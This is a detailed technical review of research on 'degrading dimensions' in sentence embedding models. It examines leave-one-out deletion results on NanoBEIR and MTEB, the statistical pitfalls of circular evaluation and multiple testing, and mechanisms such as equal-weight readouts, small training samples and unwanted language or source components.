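Almost all the remaining dimensions are improving. Deleting a dimension left the average unchanged only on NanoBEIR, for four dimensions in MPNet and 25 in E5-Mistral. Even in an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, deleting one nearly always changed the average, if only by a tiny amount. A dimension with no real effect on a task would therefore still be likely to be labeled improving or degrading.

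Degrading dimensions are the majority in four of the twelve combinations: MPNet, Contriever and E5-Mistral on retrieval, and Contriever on classification. Vector length doesn't determine their share. MPNet, Contriever and Sentence-T5 all have 768 dimensions, but on NanoBEIR 77%, 65% and 27% of them, respectively, are degrading.

Whether a dimension is degrading depends on the task, most clearly in MPNet. On retrieval (NanoBEIR), 595 of its dimensions are degrading, more than three-quarters of the total. On classification (MTEB), 246 are, fewer than a third. MTEB produced no ties, so all the other dimensions improve the average there. Even if all 246 were among the 595, the remaining 349 would lower the average on retrieval and raise it on classification, so at least 45% of MPNet's dimensions do both. By the same arithmetic, at least 122 of E5-large's dimensions do the opposite.

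Degrading dimensions are more common in retrieval than in classification for MPNet, Contriever and E5-Mistral, but more common in classification for the other three encoders. The second result is unexpected, because a trained classifier can discount a bad coordinate. In classification, the share of degrading dimensions ranges from 32% to 52%, so the fitted classifiers fall well short of making the best use of their coordinates, or many of the changes are chance fluctuations around zero.

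### How large the effects are

Takeshita and colleagues plot one point per deletion and draw a line at the score of the full embedding. For E5-large on MTEB, the points lie between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. The table gives the approximate range of each plot.

| Encoder | nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR | Average score on MTEB |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 0.574 to 0.578 | 0.6498 to 0.6506 |
| Contriever | 0.520 to 0.526 | 0.6486 to 0.6496 |
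| E5 (large) | 0.575 to 0.578 | 0.7140 to 0.7146 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.626 to 0.632 | 0.6825 to 0.6855 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 0.482 to 0.485 | 0.6222 to 0.6234 |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 0.487 to 0.491 | 0.7018 to 0.7024 |

For E5-large, the best and worst single-dimension deletions differ in classification accuracy by 0.0006, or six test texts in 10,000. Accuracy is averaged over twelve datasets, so a change of 0.0072 on one of them could alone produce this difference.

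The retrieval scores vary more, but they are based on far fewer test items. Suppose a query has one relevant document, and deleting a coordinate moves that document from second place to first. The query's nDCG@10 rises from 0.63 to 1. That raises the average of a 50-query dataset by about 0.0074 and the average over all 13 datasets by about 0.0006, which is a fifth of the range in the plot for E5-large. A single query can therefore make an otherwise neutral dimension count as degrading.

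These effects are so small that the number of degrading dimensions is a poor guide to how much performance an encoder loses to them. The 430 degrading dimensions of E5-large on MTEB might each lower its score by a few hundred-thousandths of a point. Some dimensions also have much larger effects than others, which a count doesn't show. E5-Mistral has 19 degrading dimensions whose removal changes the retrieval score by at least three standard deviations more than the mean deletion does, and 12 of the 19 are also among its 32 outlier dimensions.

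### Where they sit in the vector

The degrading dimensions are spread over the whole length of each embedding. Takeshita and colleagues describe the distribution as uniform, with no clusters, judging from the plots rather than a statistical test. They attach some importance to this because it would explain why deleting the last half of a vector affects performance about as much as deleting a random half. Either deletion would remove improving and degrading dimensions in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

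An even spread is also what one would expect from contrastive training, since the loss favours no coordinate over another.

### Removing only one kind

If the labels correctly identify dimensions that lower performance, deleting many degrading dimensions together should give better results than deleting the same number without regard to the labels. Takeshita and colleagues tested this on retrieval by removing increasing numbers of the dimensions labeled as degrading on NanoBEIR. They separately did the same with the improving dimensions, and compared both with cutting dimensions off the end of the vector.

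Sentence-T5's score kept rising as more of its degrading dimensions were removed. The scores of MPNet, E5-large, E5-Mistral and Paraphrase-MiniLM rose above those of their full embeddings and then fell, though more slowly than when dimensions were removed from the end. Contriever's score never rose, but it too fell more slowly. The gains were modest, as the plots only go up to 105% of the original score. Removing improving dimensions quickly lowered the scores of all six encoders.

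The labels therefore separate the dimensions into two groups with different effects, at least on these queries. The result for Contriever still looks odd at first. Removing any one of its 498 degrading dimensions raised the score, but removing all of them together lowered it. If the effects simply added up, removing them all would have raised the score by the sum of the individual gains.

This can happen, for example, when two coordinates both track the topic of a text and together give topic too much weight in the cosine. Deleting either one corrects the balance and improves the ranking, so both count as degrading. But deleting both removes the topic altogether and makes the ranking worse, so the information they carry is still useful.

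The encoders also differ in how many degrading dimensions the test can remove. Sentence-T5 has 204, so deleting them all removes 27% of its vector and leaves 564 coordinates. Deleting them all leaves 270 coordinates for Contriever and only 173 for MPNet. This may explain some of the difference between Sentence-T5's steady rise and the later declines in other encoders, since an embedding that has lost three-quarters of its coordinates has few left to compensate for a mistaken deletion.

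*Learning to Select* (2026) partly supports this finding with a different method, which chooses dimensions separately for each query. It found that using more than about half of the dimensions improves retrieval performance little and in some cases slightly lowers it.

### How many are shared between datasets

The labels so far are based on an average over 13 datasets. To see whether the same dimensions are degrading across datasets, Takeshita and colleagues repeated the labelling for each NanoBEIR dataset separately and counted how many datasets each dimension was degrading on.

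No dimension of any encoder was degrading on all 13 datasets, but many were degrading on several. For MPNet, more than 20% of the dimensions (over 150) lowered the score on five datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that degrading dimensions are shared across tasks, and suggest looking for methods that identify them for a particular domain, such as medicine or finance.

A dimension that is degrading on only five datasets may still be degrading on average. On a 50-query dataset, deleting one of 768 dimensions sometimes leaves every query's top ten results unchanged, so the dataset counts neither for nor against that dimension. A clear gain from the deletion on two or three datasets can also outweigh small losses on the rest. MPNet's 595 degrading dimensions therefore do not necessarily lower performance on most retrieval tasks.

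Because no dimension hurts performance on every collection, removing a fixed set of dimensions from an encoder's output can't be expected to improve results on all of them. Partial sharing is harder to interpret, because the histograms of shared dimensions don't show how much overlap would arise if the labels were assigned by chance. The analysis also covers only retrieval, so it doesn't establish whether a dimension that hurts performance on, say, the financial questions in NanoBEIR also does so when a classifier sorts requests from bank customers.

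### What the researchers conclude

Takeshita and colleagues think one likely reason random deletion lowers performance so little is that it removes degrading dimensions along with useful ones, so the effects partly cancel. Earlier researchers devised training objectives that reduce dimensional collapse, the tendency of embeddings to occupy only part of the available space, and a Transformer design that produces fewer outlier dimensions. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that similar changes to encoders might reduce the number of degrading dimensions and raise performance.

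This hope assumes that the harm comes from the encoder rather than the dataset. If a dimension hurts performance on one dataset and helps on another, a training method that suppressed it would raise the first score and lower the second. The MPNet counts imply that such trade-offs between retrieval and classification are common, if the labels are correct.

The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what causes degrading dimensions or when in training they appear. Finding out would require running the analysis on checkpoints saved during pretraining and contrastive training. They saved checkpoints while training encoders from BERT and T5, but used them to study the effect of removing half the dimensions at once. They also trained T5's encoder with three random seeds and found that truncation lowered performance by nearly the same amount each time, but they don't report how many dimensions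 were degrading in each encoder. Those counts would have shown whether a share such as MPNet's 77% is stable across runs of the same training recipe.

Another limit is that testing one dimension at a time leaves out combined effects, and the decline in Contriever's score shows that these matter. The study's encoders and datasets are also all English, so the shares could differ in other languages.

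### No test on held-out data

The removal test uses the NanoBEIR labels, and the paper mentions no separate queries for measuring the result. This biases the test towards confirming the labels. A dimension was labelled degrading if deleting it helped on these queries, so deleting it again on the same queries will tend to help, even if it wouldn't on new ones. The same bias would make removing the improving dimensions look more damaging than it is.

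A fairer test would take little extra work. One could label the dimensions on half of each dataset's queries and score the deletions on the other half. With 50 queries per dataset, the halves would be small, but most of the full BEIR datasets have several hundred queries or more. One could also label the dimensions on NanoBEIR and score the deletions on BEIR queries that NanoBEIR leaves out.

Takeshita and colleagues published the study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, where it won the People's Choice Award. The published version does not describe a split between the queries used to choose the dimensions and those used to test their removal. Their next paper on the subject, *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026), tested truncation on eight public encoders and ten that they trained themselves, over 24 retrieval and classification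 tasks. It cites the earlier paper for its finding that truncation lowers performance only slightly, but does not return to degrading dimensions. The reported gains from removing degrading dimensions therefore still haven't been checked on separate queries.

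## Telling real harm from chance

A leave-one-out effect measured on NanoBEIR's 649 queries only estimates the average effect over all the queries people might type. A dimension whose true average effect is zero can still look slightly harmful or helpful by chance.

The size of these chance effects depends on how many queries a deletion affects, which Takeshita and colleagues don't report. Suppose that deleting a dimension changes the nDCG@10 of 20 queries by 0.1 each, up or down at random. The sum of the 20 changes has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, and dividing by all 649 queries gives 0.0007 for the average score. Among 768 such deletions, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 0.004. The scores in the published plot for MPNet span about the same range, so under these assumptions chance could produce the whole range even if no dimension does lasting harm.

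If every true effect were zero, about half the dimensions would count as degrading on average. If every dimension instead helped slightly, with a true effect of +0.0004 and the same noise, about 28% would still look degrading. Sentence-T5, Paraphrase-MiniLM and E5-large have shares of 27% to 30% on NanoBEIR, which could occur even if all their dimensions were mildly helpful.

NanoBEIR is large enough for its usual purpose, comparing whole encoders. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) compared 18 models on NanoBEIR and BEIR and judged NanoBEIR an adequate substitute for BEIR. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a collection of 551 small retrieval tasks, found a rank correlation of 0.973 between NanoBEIR and BEIR over 19 models. It also resampled the tasks 2,000 times and found that models about 0.1 points apart on a 100-point scale swapped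 places with a probability of 31% to 45%. That gap is 0.001 in nDCG@10, about the size of many single-dimension effects. The comparison is not exact, because two encoders give different results on many queries, whereas deleting one coordinate changes the results of few. A single-dimension effect therefore has less noise, but it is also smaller.

### One reference score for every comparison

MPNet's 768 labels are not independent, because each comes from a comparison with the same number, the score of the full embedding. Treating them as independent coin flips can therefore overstate how unlikely its 77% share of degrading dimensions is to arise by chance. Under that assumption, the count of degrading dimensions would have a mean of 384 and a standard deviation of about 14, which puts the observed 595 about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

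Suppose a relevant document ranks eleventh for a query, with a similarity just below that of the irrelevant document in tenth place. Deleting any dimension that happens to reverse their order raises nDCG@10, and no deletion can lower the score by changing the order of this pair. If the relevant document is instead tenth by the same tiny margin, reversing the pair can only lower the score. A full embedding that orders most of a benchmark's near-ties wrongly will therefore seem to have many degrading dimensions, and one that orders most of them correctly will seem to have few.

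In an extreme case, the full embedding and its 768 shortened versions would be equally good, and their scores would differ only by independent errors of the same size. The full embedding would then be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 769 scores, so every share of degrading dimensions from 0 to 100% would be equally likely. A share at least as far from one half as MPNet's would occur about 45% of the time. Real errors are neither fully independent nor fully shared, so the truth is somewhere between this case and the coin flips, but one can't tell where without the scores for each query.

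Comparing hundreds of deletions with one reference score is like comparing several treatments with one control group in a clinical trial. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of regulators' positions, explains that sharing a control group, rather than using separate ones, leaves the expected number of false positives unchanged. Sharing lowers the chance of at least one false positive but raises the chance of two or more. False positives therefore occur in clusters, and a benchmark with hundreds of deletions can produce a very large one.

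A lopsided count, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence. E5-large's 30% on NanoBEIR doesn't show that it uses its coordinates better than MPNet does. MPNet's 77% on retrieval and 32% on classification also don't establish that hundreds of its dimensions help one task and hurt the other. The same pattern would appear if the reference score were low by chance on one benchmark and high by chance on the other.

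### Choosing and scoring on the same queries

The same queries were used to label dimensions as degrading and to measure the gains from removing those dimensions together. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to select what to test and then to test it.

The noise in the earlier example is enough to produce such a gain. If all 768 true effects are zero and the sampling errors have a standard deviation of 0.0007, the dimensions whose removal happens to raise the score raise it by about 0.00055 on average. If the errors add up, deleting 20 of these dimensions raises the score on the same queries by 0.011. This is an improvement of about 2% for an encoder that scores 0.576, as MPNet does, but the expected improvement on new queries is zero.

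Deleting a coordinate removes its term from the dot product, which tends to raise the score if that term favoured the wrong documents for the benchmark's queries. Deleting many such coordinates removes many small errors on the same queries and documents, so the relevant documents keep rising in the ranking. In effect, the procedure fits 768 keep-or-delete choices to 649 queries.

Other research on choosing dimensions has the same weakness. *Statistical Foundations of DIME* (D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that select dimensions separately for each query. Most of these methods require choosing what share of dimensions to keep, and researchers often tune that share on the test set because there is no validation set. The best share varies from 40% for one combination of encoder and collection to 80% for another. D'Erasmo and colleagues replace the tuning with a rule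 that estimates from each query how many dimensions to keep. In most of their comparisons, the rule's scores did not differ significantly from those of the fixed shares.

### Sharing across datasets

More than 20% of MPNet's dimensions are degrading on five of the 13 NanoBEIR datasets. Takeshita and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sharing between tasks.

Judging this figure requires knowing how much sharing would occur by chance. Suppose each dimension has the same probability p of being degrading on any one dataset, independently of the other datasets. The expected fraction of dimensions that are degrading on exactly five of 13 datasets is then 1,287 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁸, where 1,287 is the number of ways to pick five datasets from 13. The expected fraction degrading on all 13 is p¹³.

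| Probability on each dataset | Degrading on exactly 5 of 13 | Expected number, of 768, degrading on all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 22% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.09 |

These probabilities are illustrative, because the study doesn't give the rate for each dataset. But if the rate were 0.4 and a dimension's effect on one dataset were unrelated to its effect on the others, we would still expect both the published figure for MPNet and the finding that no dimension is degrading on all 13.

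If some dimensions were harmful on almost every dataset and others on almost none, the histogram would have more dimensions at both ends, degrading on ten or more datasets or on none or one, than the formula predicts. At a rate of 0.4, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of dimensions, or about six of MPNet's 768, would be degrading on ten or more. A better comparison would shuffle the labels among the dimensions within each dataset, which keeps each dataset's own rate, and then recount. Even then, an excess at the low end might not reflect real sharing. A coordinate whose values are all tiny changes few rankings anywhere, so it can be degrading on few datasets because deleting it does nothing.

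### Effects too large for chance

The evidence for real harm is much stronger in one encoder, E5-Mistral. If the effects of its 4,096 dimensions on retrieval were normally distributed, only five or six would be expected to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean on the harmful side, but 19 do.

That calculation isn't conclusive by itself. Deleting a dimension with unusually large values changes more rankings, so the effect is noisier, and a mix of more and less noisy effects produces more extreme values than a normal distribution does. But such noise should lower scores about as often as it raises them. Scores after single deletions range from about 0.626 to 0.632, while deleting random groups of ordinary dimensions leaves the score at about 0.626, so nearly all the large effects are gains.

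A separate experiment by Takeshita and colleagues avoids circular selection by choosing dimensions without looking at any retrieval score. They averaged the embeddings of all the NanoBEIR queries and picked out the dimensions with abnormal values in this average. E5-Mistral had 32 of these outlier dimensions. Deleting them gave an nDCG@10 of 0.651, compared with an average of 0.626 for deleting ten sets of 32 other dimensions. The standard deviation across those ten sets, which measures only the effect of the choice of dimensions, was 0.0006. The gain of 0.025 is also large compared with the noise from the choice of queries. Even if the deletion randomly raised or lowered the score of each of the 649 queries by 0.1, the average change would have a standard deviation of only 0.004.

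The researchers considered this gain too small to explain why random deletion lowers performance so little. It is still the strongest sign in their study that some coordinates actually harm performance, at least on these 13 datasets. In the other five encoders, deleting the outlier dimensions gave scores within about 0.001 of the control sets.

### Consistent effects from arbitrary directions

A small random control, like the one for E5-Mistral's outliers, can rule out some explanations but not others. 苅山 (2026), in *文埋め込み方向介入評価における符号一貫性の擬似生成* (roughly, "Spurious sign consistency in evaluating directional interventions on sentence embeddings"), studied a related kind of evidence. Researchers sometimes move embeddings along a direction, find that a score changes the same way for many inputs, and may then conclude that the direction stands for something meaningful.

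The experiment used a Japanese encoder, Ruri v3, and 200 queries from the Japanese part of MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval benchmark. The 256 directions came from dictionary learning, which approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set. 苅山 added a fixed amount of one direction to every query embedding, rescaled the result to length one, and reranked the 1,000 documents that originally ranked highest. Each query scored +1 if its nDCG@10 rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. The direction's consistency is the absolute value of the average of these scores over the 200 queries.

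| Condition | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| 80 most active learned directions | 0.071 |
| Random directions | 0.024 |
| Learned directions, after removing the first principal component from the embeddings | 0.024 |
| Moving along the first principal component itself | 0.095 |

The learned directions were about three times as consistent as random ones, but removing a single principal component from the embeddings reduced their consistency to the random level. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, had a similar effect. After whitening, the learned directions averaged 0.020, random choices from the learned set 0.019, and random directions 0.015.

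苅山's explanation is that the embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. Moving a query can then shift the scores of many documents systematically, and reranking a fixed set of candidates turns this shift into changes at the boundaries between ranks. The learned directions did not have to point along the first principal component for this to happen, since their alignment with it had almost no correlation with their consistency (0.013).

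The measure discards the sign, so its average is above zero even for meaningless directions. If one query in five changed, with rises and falls equally likely, the measure would average about 0.025 over 200 queries. The random directions are close to that level. The drop to 0.024 shows that the learned directions' consistency was poor evidence that they mean something. It doesn't prove that they are meaningless, because removing the first principal component may also remove something meaningful they had in common.

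Degrading dimensions should be compared with arbitrary directions in the embedding, which can be deleted by subtracting each vector's component along them. If coordinates are not special, deleting an arbitrary direction should raise the score about as often as deleting a coordinate does. The directions should match the coordinates in mean and variance, since a direction with larger values disturbs more rankings. If deleting coordinates still raised the score more often, one would repeat the comparison after removing the average embedding and the leading principal component. A gain that then vanished could still be real, but it would come from the overall shape of the embeddings rather than from particular coordinates.

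### What a sound test would involve

A sound test uses separate queries for labelling and scoring, and bases every choice on the labelling queries, including how many dimensions to delete and in what order. Such a test would be enough to determine whether removing the degrading dimensions as a group helps on new queries, and it needs only one comparison per encoder.

That comparison should be paired, using the difference between the two embeddings' scores on each query, so that differences in difficulty between queries cancel out. A permutation test repeatedly flips the sign of each query's difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) computed more than 500 million p-values on simulated retrieval data and found that the permutation test and the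 t-test give false alarms at the intended rate. A common form of the bootstrap, which resamples queries, gave p-values that were too small, and Urbano and colleagues advise against using the Wilcoxon and sign tests.

Their simulations compared whole retrieval systems, which differ on many queries. Deleting one coordinate leaves most queries' scores unchanged, which gives the test few differences to use. If only five queries' scores change, there are 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value for a gain is 1/32.

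*VecDBLens* (2026) compares embedding models at their original sizes and at a common 512 dimensions. It treats queries with the same set of relevant images as one cluster, so that near-copies of a query don't count as independent evidence.

Identifying individual harmful dimensions is harder than testing them as a group. With 768 tests at the 5% level, about 38 dimensions would appear harmful by chance even if none were. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%, but each dimension then needs a p-value below 0.000065. A permutation test can reach this only if the scores of at least 14 queries change, and if exactly 14 change, all must improve. Under the noise assumed earlier, detecting a true harm of 0.001 four times out of five would take about 6,700 queries, ten times as many as NanoBEIR has. The full BEIR has enough queries overall,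 but not on every dataset.

A looser standard, the false discovery rate, limits the expected share of false alarms among the dimensions a test flags. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* argues for it where several treatments share a control group. It suits pruning because deleting a few harmless dimensions along with the harmful ones does little damage. The permutation test can also account for the shared reference score if it flips a query's sign for all 768 dimensions at once. Counting the degrading dimensions after each round of flips would show how unusual a count of 595 is.

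Finally, the result has to hold on datasets that weren't used to choose the dimensions, because a narrow confidence interval on one dataset doesn't guarantee that it will hold on others. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) found that on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, queries in crowded regions of the embedding space lost less nDCG@10 than others when PCA cut the embeddings to 32 dimensions. The partial correlation was 0.249, with a confidence interval from 0.129 to 0.354. On NFCorpus, a medical collection with slightly more queries, it was −0.028, and the interval included zero.

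### The nearest existing tests

No known study applies all these steps to single coordinates of a text encoder. Some studies meet part of the standard by choosing what to remove without using relevance labels or test scores.

Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, examined six models that embed images and texts in a common space. They computed the directions along which the embeddings vary least and removed those below a threshold. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random, 500 times. In one version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model, 164 of 768 directions fell below the threshold. Removing them lowered accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, from 91.2% to 91.1%, while random removals lowered it to 89.3%. Accuracy didn't rise for any of the six models. In this test, the low-variance directions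 contributed almost nothing to classification accuracy, but there was no sign that they reduced it.

Retrieval gives a more encouraging result. Zuo and Khashabi (2026), in *More Than Efficiency*, fitted PCA to the queries of each dataset and kept 90% of the dimensions. This raised nDCG@10 in 95 of 126 combinations of encoder and dataset. The combinations are not independent, since nine encoders share the same 14 datasets, but most encoders improved on 12 of the 14. Fitting PCA to queries and documents together helped in only 71 combinations. Because the method used no relevance labels, the gains can't come from selecting dimensions by their test scores. But some of the gains may come from subtracting the average embedding, a step in PCA which changes cosine similarities even when every dimension is kept.

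*Learning to Select* trains a selector and tests it on new queries, where it typically matches or beats the full embedding with 20% to 40% of the dimensions. However, the selector picks a different set of dimensions for each query, so this result doesn't show that any fixed set is harmful.

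## Why a dimension can lower performance

A dimension could lower performance for at least four reasons: the readout gives every dimension the same weight, the classifier has too few labelled examples, the encoder represents things the task doesn't need, or the dimension has abnormally large values. Several of these can affect the same dimension at once.

### Equal weights

In retrieval, a dimension can carry useful information and still lower the score, because the dot product has no way to give it less weight than the others. Take a query q, a relevant document d and an irrelevant document d′. The relevant document ranks higher if the margin between the two dot products is positive:

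q · d − q · d′ = q₁(d₁ − d′₁) + … + qₙ(dₙ − d′ₙ)

Over many such triples, the term for dimension i has a mean mᵢ and a variance sᵢ. The mean is the dimension's signal, the average amount by which it favours relevant documents, and the variance is its noise. If the terms are independent and normally distributed, with means adding up to M and variances to V, then the margin is also normal. The two documents are in the right order with probability Φ(M/√V), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

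Deleting dimension j changes the ratio M/√V to (M − mⱼ)/√(V − sⱼ). As long as the remaining signal is positive, the ratio goes up if

(1 − mⱼ/M)² > 1 − sⱼ/V

When the dimension is one of many, mⱼ/M is small and the left side is close to 1 − 2mⱼ/M. The condition then becomes

mⱼ/M < ½ × sⱼ/V

Deleting a dimension helps if its share of the signal is less than half its share of the noise. The factor of one half arises because the signal-to-noise ratio uses the square root of the noise, which makes the ratio less sensitive to noise than to signal.

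For example, suppose nine dimensions each have a mean of 0.3 and a tenth has a mean of 0.09, all with a variance of 1. The tenth contributes 3.2% of the signal and 10% of the noise, so it meets the condition.

| Readout | M/√V | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all ten dimensions | 0.882 | 81.1% |
| Equal weights, without the tenth | 0.900 | 81.6% |
| Best weights, all ten dimensions | 0.904 | 81.7% |

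With equal weights, the tenth dimension would need a mean of about 0.146, nearly half that of the others, to improve performance. The best weights are proportional to mᵢ/sᵢ, which gives the tenth dimension 0.3 times the weight of each of the others. The ratio is then the square root of the sum of all the mᵢ²/sᵢ, so any dimension with a nonzero mean increases it. The tenth dimension therefore lowers performance when the readout uses equal weights but raises it when the readout uses the best weights.

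An encoder can build such weights into the embeddings. Multiplying the tenth coordinate by 0.55 in every query and document multiplies its term in the dot product by about 0.3, which makes the plain dot product as good as the best-weighted one. Contrastive training can adjust the scale of each coordinate, but it produces one set of scales for all its training data, and a particular collection may need different ones. Similar reasoning applies to single queries in models that treat a query embedding as a noisy version of an ideal one.

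The condition also means that not all dimensions can be degrading, because the shares of signal and the shares of noise each add up to one. A large majority can be, if the rest carry most of the signal. MPNet, for example, has 595 degrading dimensions on NanoBEIR. If the noise were spread evenly across dimensions, those 595 could hold at most 39% of the signal, and the other 173 would have to hold at least 61%.

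Removing all 498 of Contriever's degrading dimensions lowered its score, which doesn't fit this simple model. In the model, deleting a degrading dimension removes a larger share of the noise than of the signal. This makes the remaining degrading dimensions worse by comparison, so deleting all of them should help even more. Either many of the dimensions were labeled degrading by chance, or the model's terms are not independent.

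The condition changes when the terms are correlated, because deleting dimension j then lowers the variance by sⱼ + 2cⱼ, where cⱼ is the covariance between its term and the sum of the others. If cⱼ is below −sⱼ/2, even a dimension with no signal improves the ranking, because its errors cancel some of the others' errors. That dimension can stop helping, or start to lower performance, after other dimensions are removed.

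### Too few examples to set the weights

A trained classifier can weight its coordinates, but it must estimate the weights from labelled examples. *A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) gives an example of how this estimation can go wrong.

Two equally common classes share N independent features, each with a variance of 1. Feature i has a mean of 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, so every feature carries some signal, but less than the one before it. If the means are known, the best classifier uses them as weights and has an error rate of Φ(−√H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This sum grows without limit, so the error rate approaches zero as N increases.

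Now suppose that the classifier estimates each mean by averaging n labelled examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. Every weight then has an error with variance 1/n, however weak its feature is. The error rate becomes approximately

Φ( −H / √( (1 + 1/n)H + N/n ) )

H grows only as fast as the logarithm of N, while N/n grows in proportion to N. As N grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error rate approaches one half, the same as guessing. The table gives approximate error rates for 20 labelled examples.

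| Features | Means known | Means estimated from 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 33% |

The condition for a degrading dimension applies here too. With 100 features and 20 examples, feature 60 has a mean contribution of 1/60, or 0.32% of the total signal. It contributes 0.65% of the total noise, mostly from the error in its estimated weight. Deleting it therefore helps very slightly on average. The same is true of every weaker feature, so about 40 of the 100 are degrading even though all are informative.

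37steps' *trunks example*, a post on a pattern-recognition blog, compares three classifiers on this problem with 25 examples per class. The simplest, which assigns each case to the class with the nearer mean, beat both Fisher's linear discriminant and a support vector machine at every number of features. Fisher's discriminant also estimates correlations between features. The features in this problem are uncorrelated, but small samples contain accidental correlations. Its error rate peaked sharply at 50 features, the total number of examples.

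The post also explains why the effect is usually weaker in practice. In Trunk's example, each added feature is less useful than the last. When 37steps added the features in random order, the average error rate no longer rose, although it ended at the same value once all the features were included. Shrinking the weaker features in advance also removed the rise and gave a better final result, but this requires knowing which features are weak, and a weak feature can look strong in a small sample.

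Trunk's result is one case of a more general theorem. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied a classifier that estimates the best weights from the retrieval example by dividing each feature's estimated difference in class means by its estimated variance. Their theorem uses the squared difference between the true class means divided by the variance, summed over all p features. They proved that if this sum grows more slowly than √(p/n), where n is the number of training examples, the classifier's worst-case error rate approaches one half. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) credits them with the first quantitative account of noise accumulation in classification. Statisticians already knew that noise accumulates in regression.

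Their simulation had 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, many of them only slightly. They used 30 training examples and 200 test examples per class, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Using all the features gave an average error rate of 25.2%. Ranking the features by a t-statistic, which compares the difference in means with its standard error, and keeping only the best few lowered the error rate to 1.3%. Ranking them by their true differences lowered it to 0.2%. They chose the features without using the test examples, so this gain isn't circular.

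Fan and Fan point out that even when the informative features have been correctly identified, the best classifier leaves some of them out, because faint features can add more noise than signal. Their rule for choosing how many features to use selected about 30 on average and had an error rate of 1.5%. On real data, they distinguished two types of leukaemia using 11 of 7,129 genes, with one error in 34 test samples.

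This mechanism could explain some of the degrading dimensions that Takeshita and colleagues found in classification. It can't explain those in retrieval, since cosine similarity has no weights to estimate. Logistic regression also differs from the classifiers in these examples, because it fits all its weights jointly and usually includes a penalty that shrinks them. Repeating the deletions with more labelled examples would test the explanation directly. If limited data were the cause, the number of degrading dimensions should fall.

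Studies that train embeddings at different sizes show a similar pattern, but the cause is less clear. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) cite earlier findings on embeddings of the nodes in a network. Performance usually improves up to some number of dimensions, then levels off or declines. Each size is trained separately, so a decline may come from the embeddings as well as from the classifier.

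### Information the task doesn't need

Training may cause an encoder to represent a property strongly even if the property is irrelevant to the task. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) measured this for a text's language and its source.

They trace the problem partly to the batches used in contrastive training. Developers often fill a batch with texts from a single source, so the encoder must tell them apart by content. A component of the embedding that encodes the source is then nearly the same for every text in the batch. It adds about the same amount to every similarity and hardly affects the loss, so training tends not to remove it. Texts from different sources can end up in different regions of the space, especially if few training pairs connect them. Multilingual encoders have a similar problem. Even when their training includes translations, large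 amounts of monolingual text tend to push the languages apart.

The component does no harm when all the texts in a collection come from one source. But in a mixed collection, it raises the similarity between any two texts that share a source or a language, regardless of their topics.

Fan and colleagues ran one test on summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, which exist in German, French and Italian. They pooled summaries in two languages, took one summary as the query, and searched for its counterpart in the other language. They measured recall@1, the share of queries for which the counterpart ranked first. They then repeated the search after applying LEACE, which removes information about a given label, in this case language, from embeddings. LEACE computes the smallest linear change after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess would. With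 two languages, it removes a single direction.

| Encoder | Collection | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-base | Swiss cases, German and French | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Multilingual E5-large | Swiss cases, German and Italian | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Multilingual E5-small | US cases, Wikipedia and LexisNexis | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| MiniLM | US cases, Wikipedia and LexisNexis | 0.231 | 0.313 |

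For the U.S. Supreme Court cases, the label was the source of the summary. LEACE used only the language or source labels, not which summaries belonged together, so these gains avoid the circularity of choosing dimensions by their retrieval scores. They are also far larger than any gain from deleting a single coordinate in Takeshita and colleagues' experiment.

The gains were largest where the unwanted property dominated the embeddings. In the German and French collection, the first principal component separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across all collections of paired documents, the share of variance in the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1.

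Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, asked whether the same benefit is possible without labels. They computed principal components on one part of each collection and tested on documents from the rest. With all three Swiss languages pooled, removing the first component from multilingual E5-small raised Recall@10 from 0.49 to 0.90. Removing the first two raised it to 0.97, as high as LEACE with the true language labels.

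After the first component was removed, a linear classifier could still distinguish the languages well, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The embedding therefore still contained information about language, so retrieval had failed because of how much language contributed to the cosine, not merely because it was present. This agrees with the margin condition, in which the harm a dimension does depends on its share of the noise.

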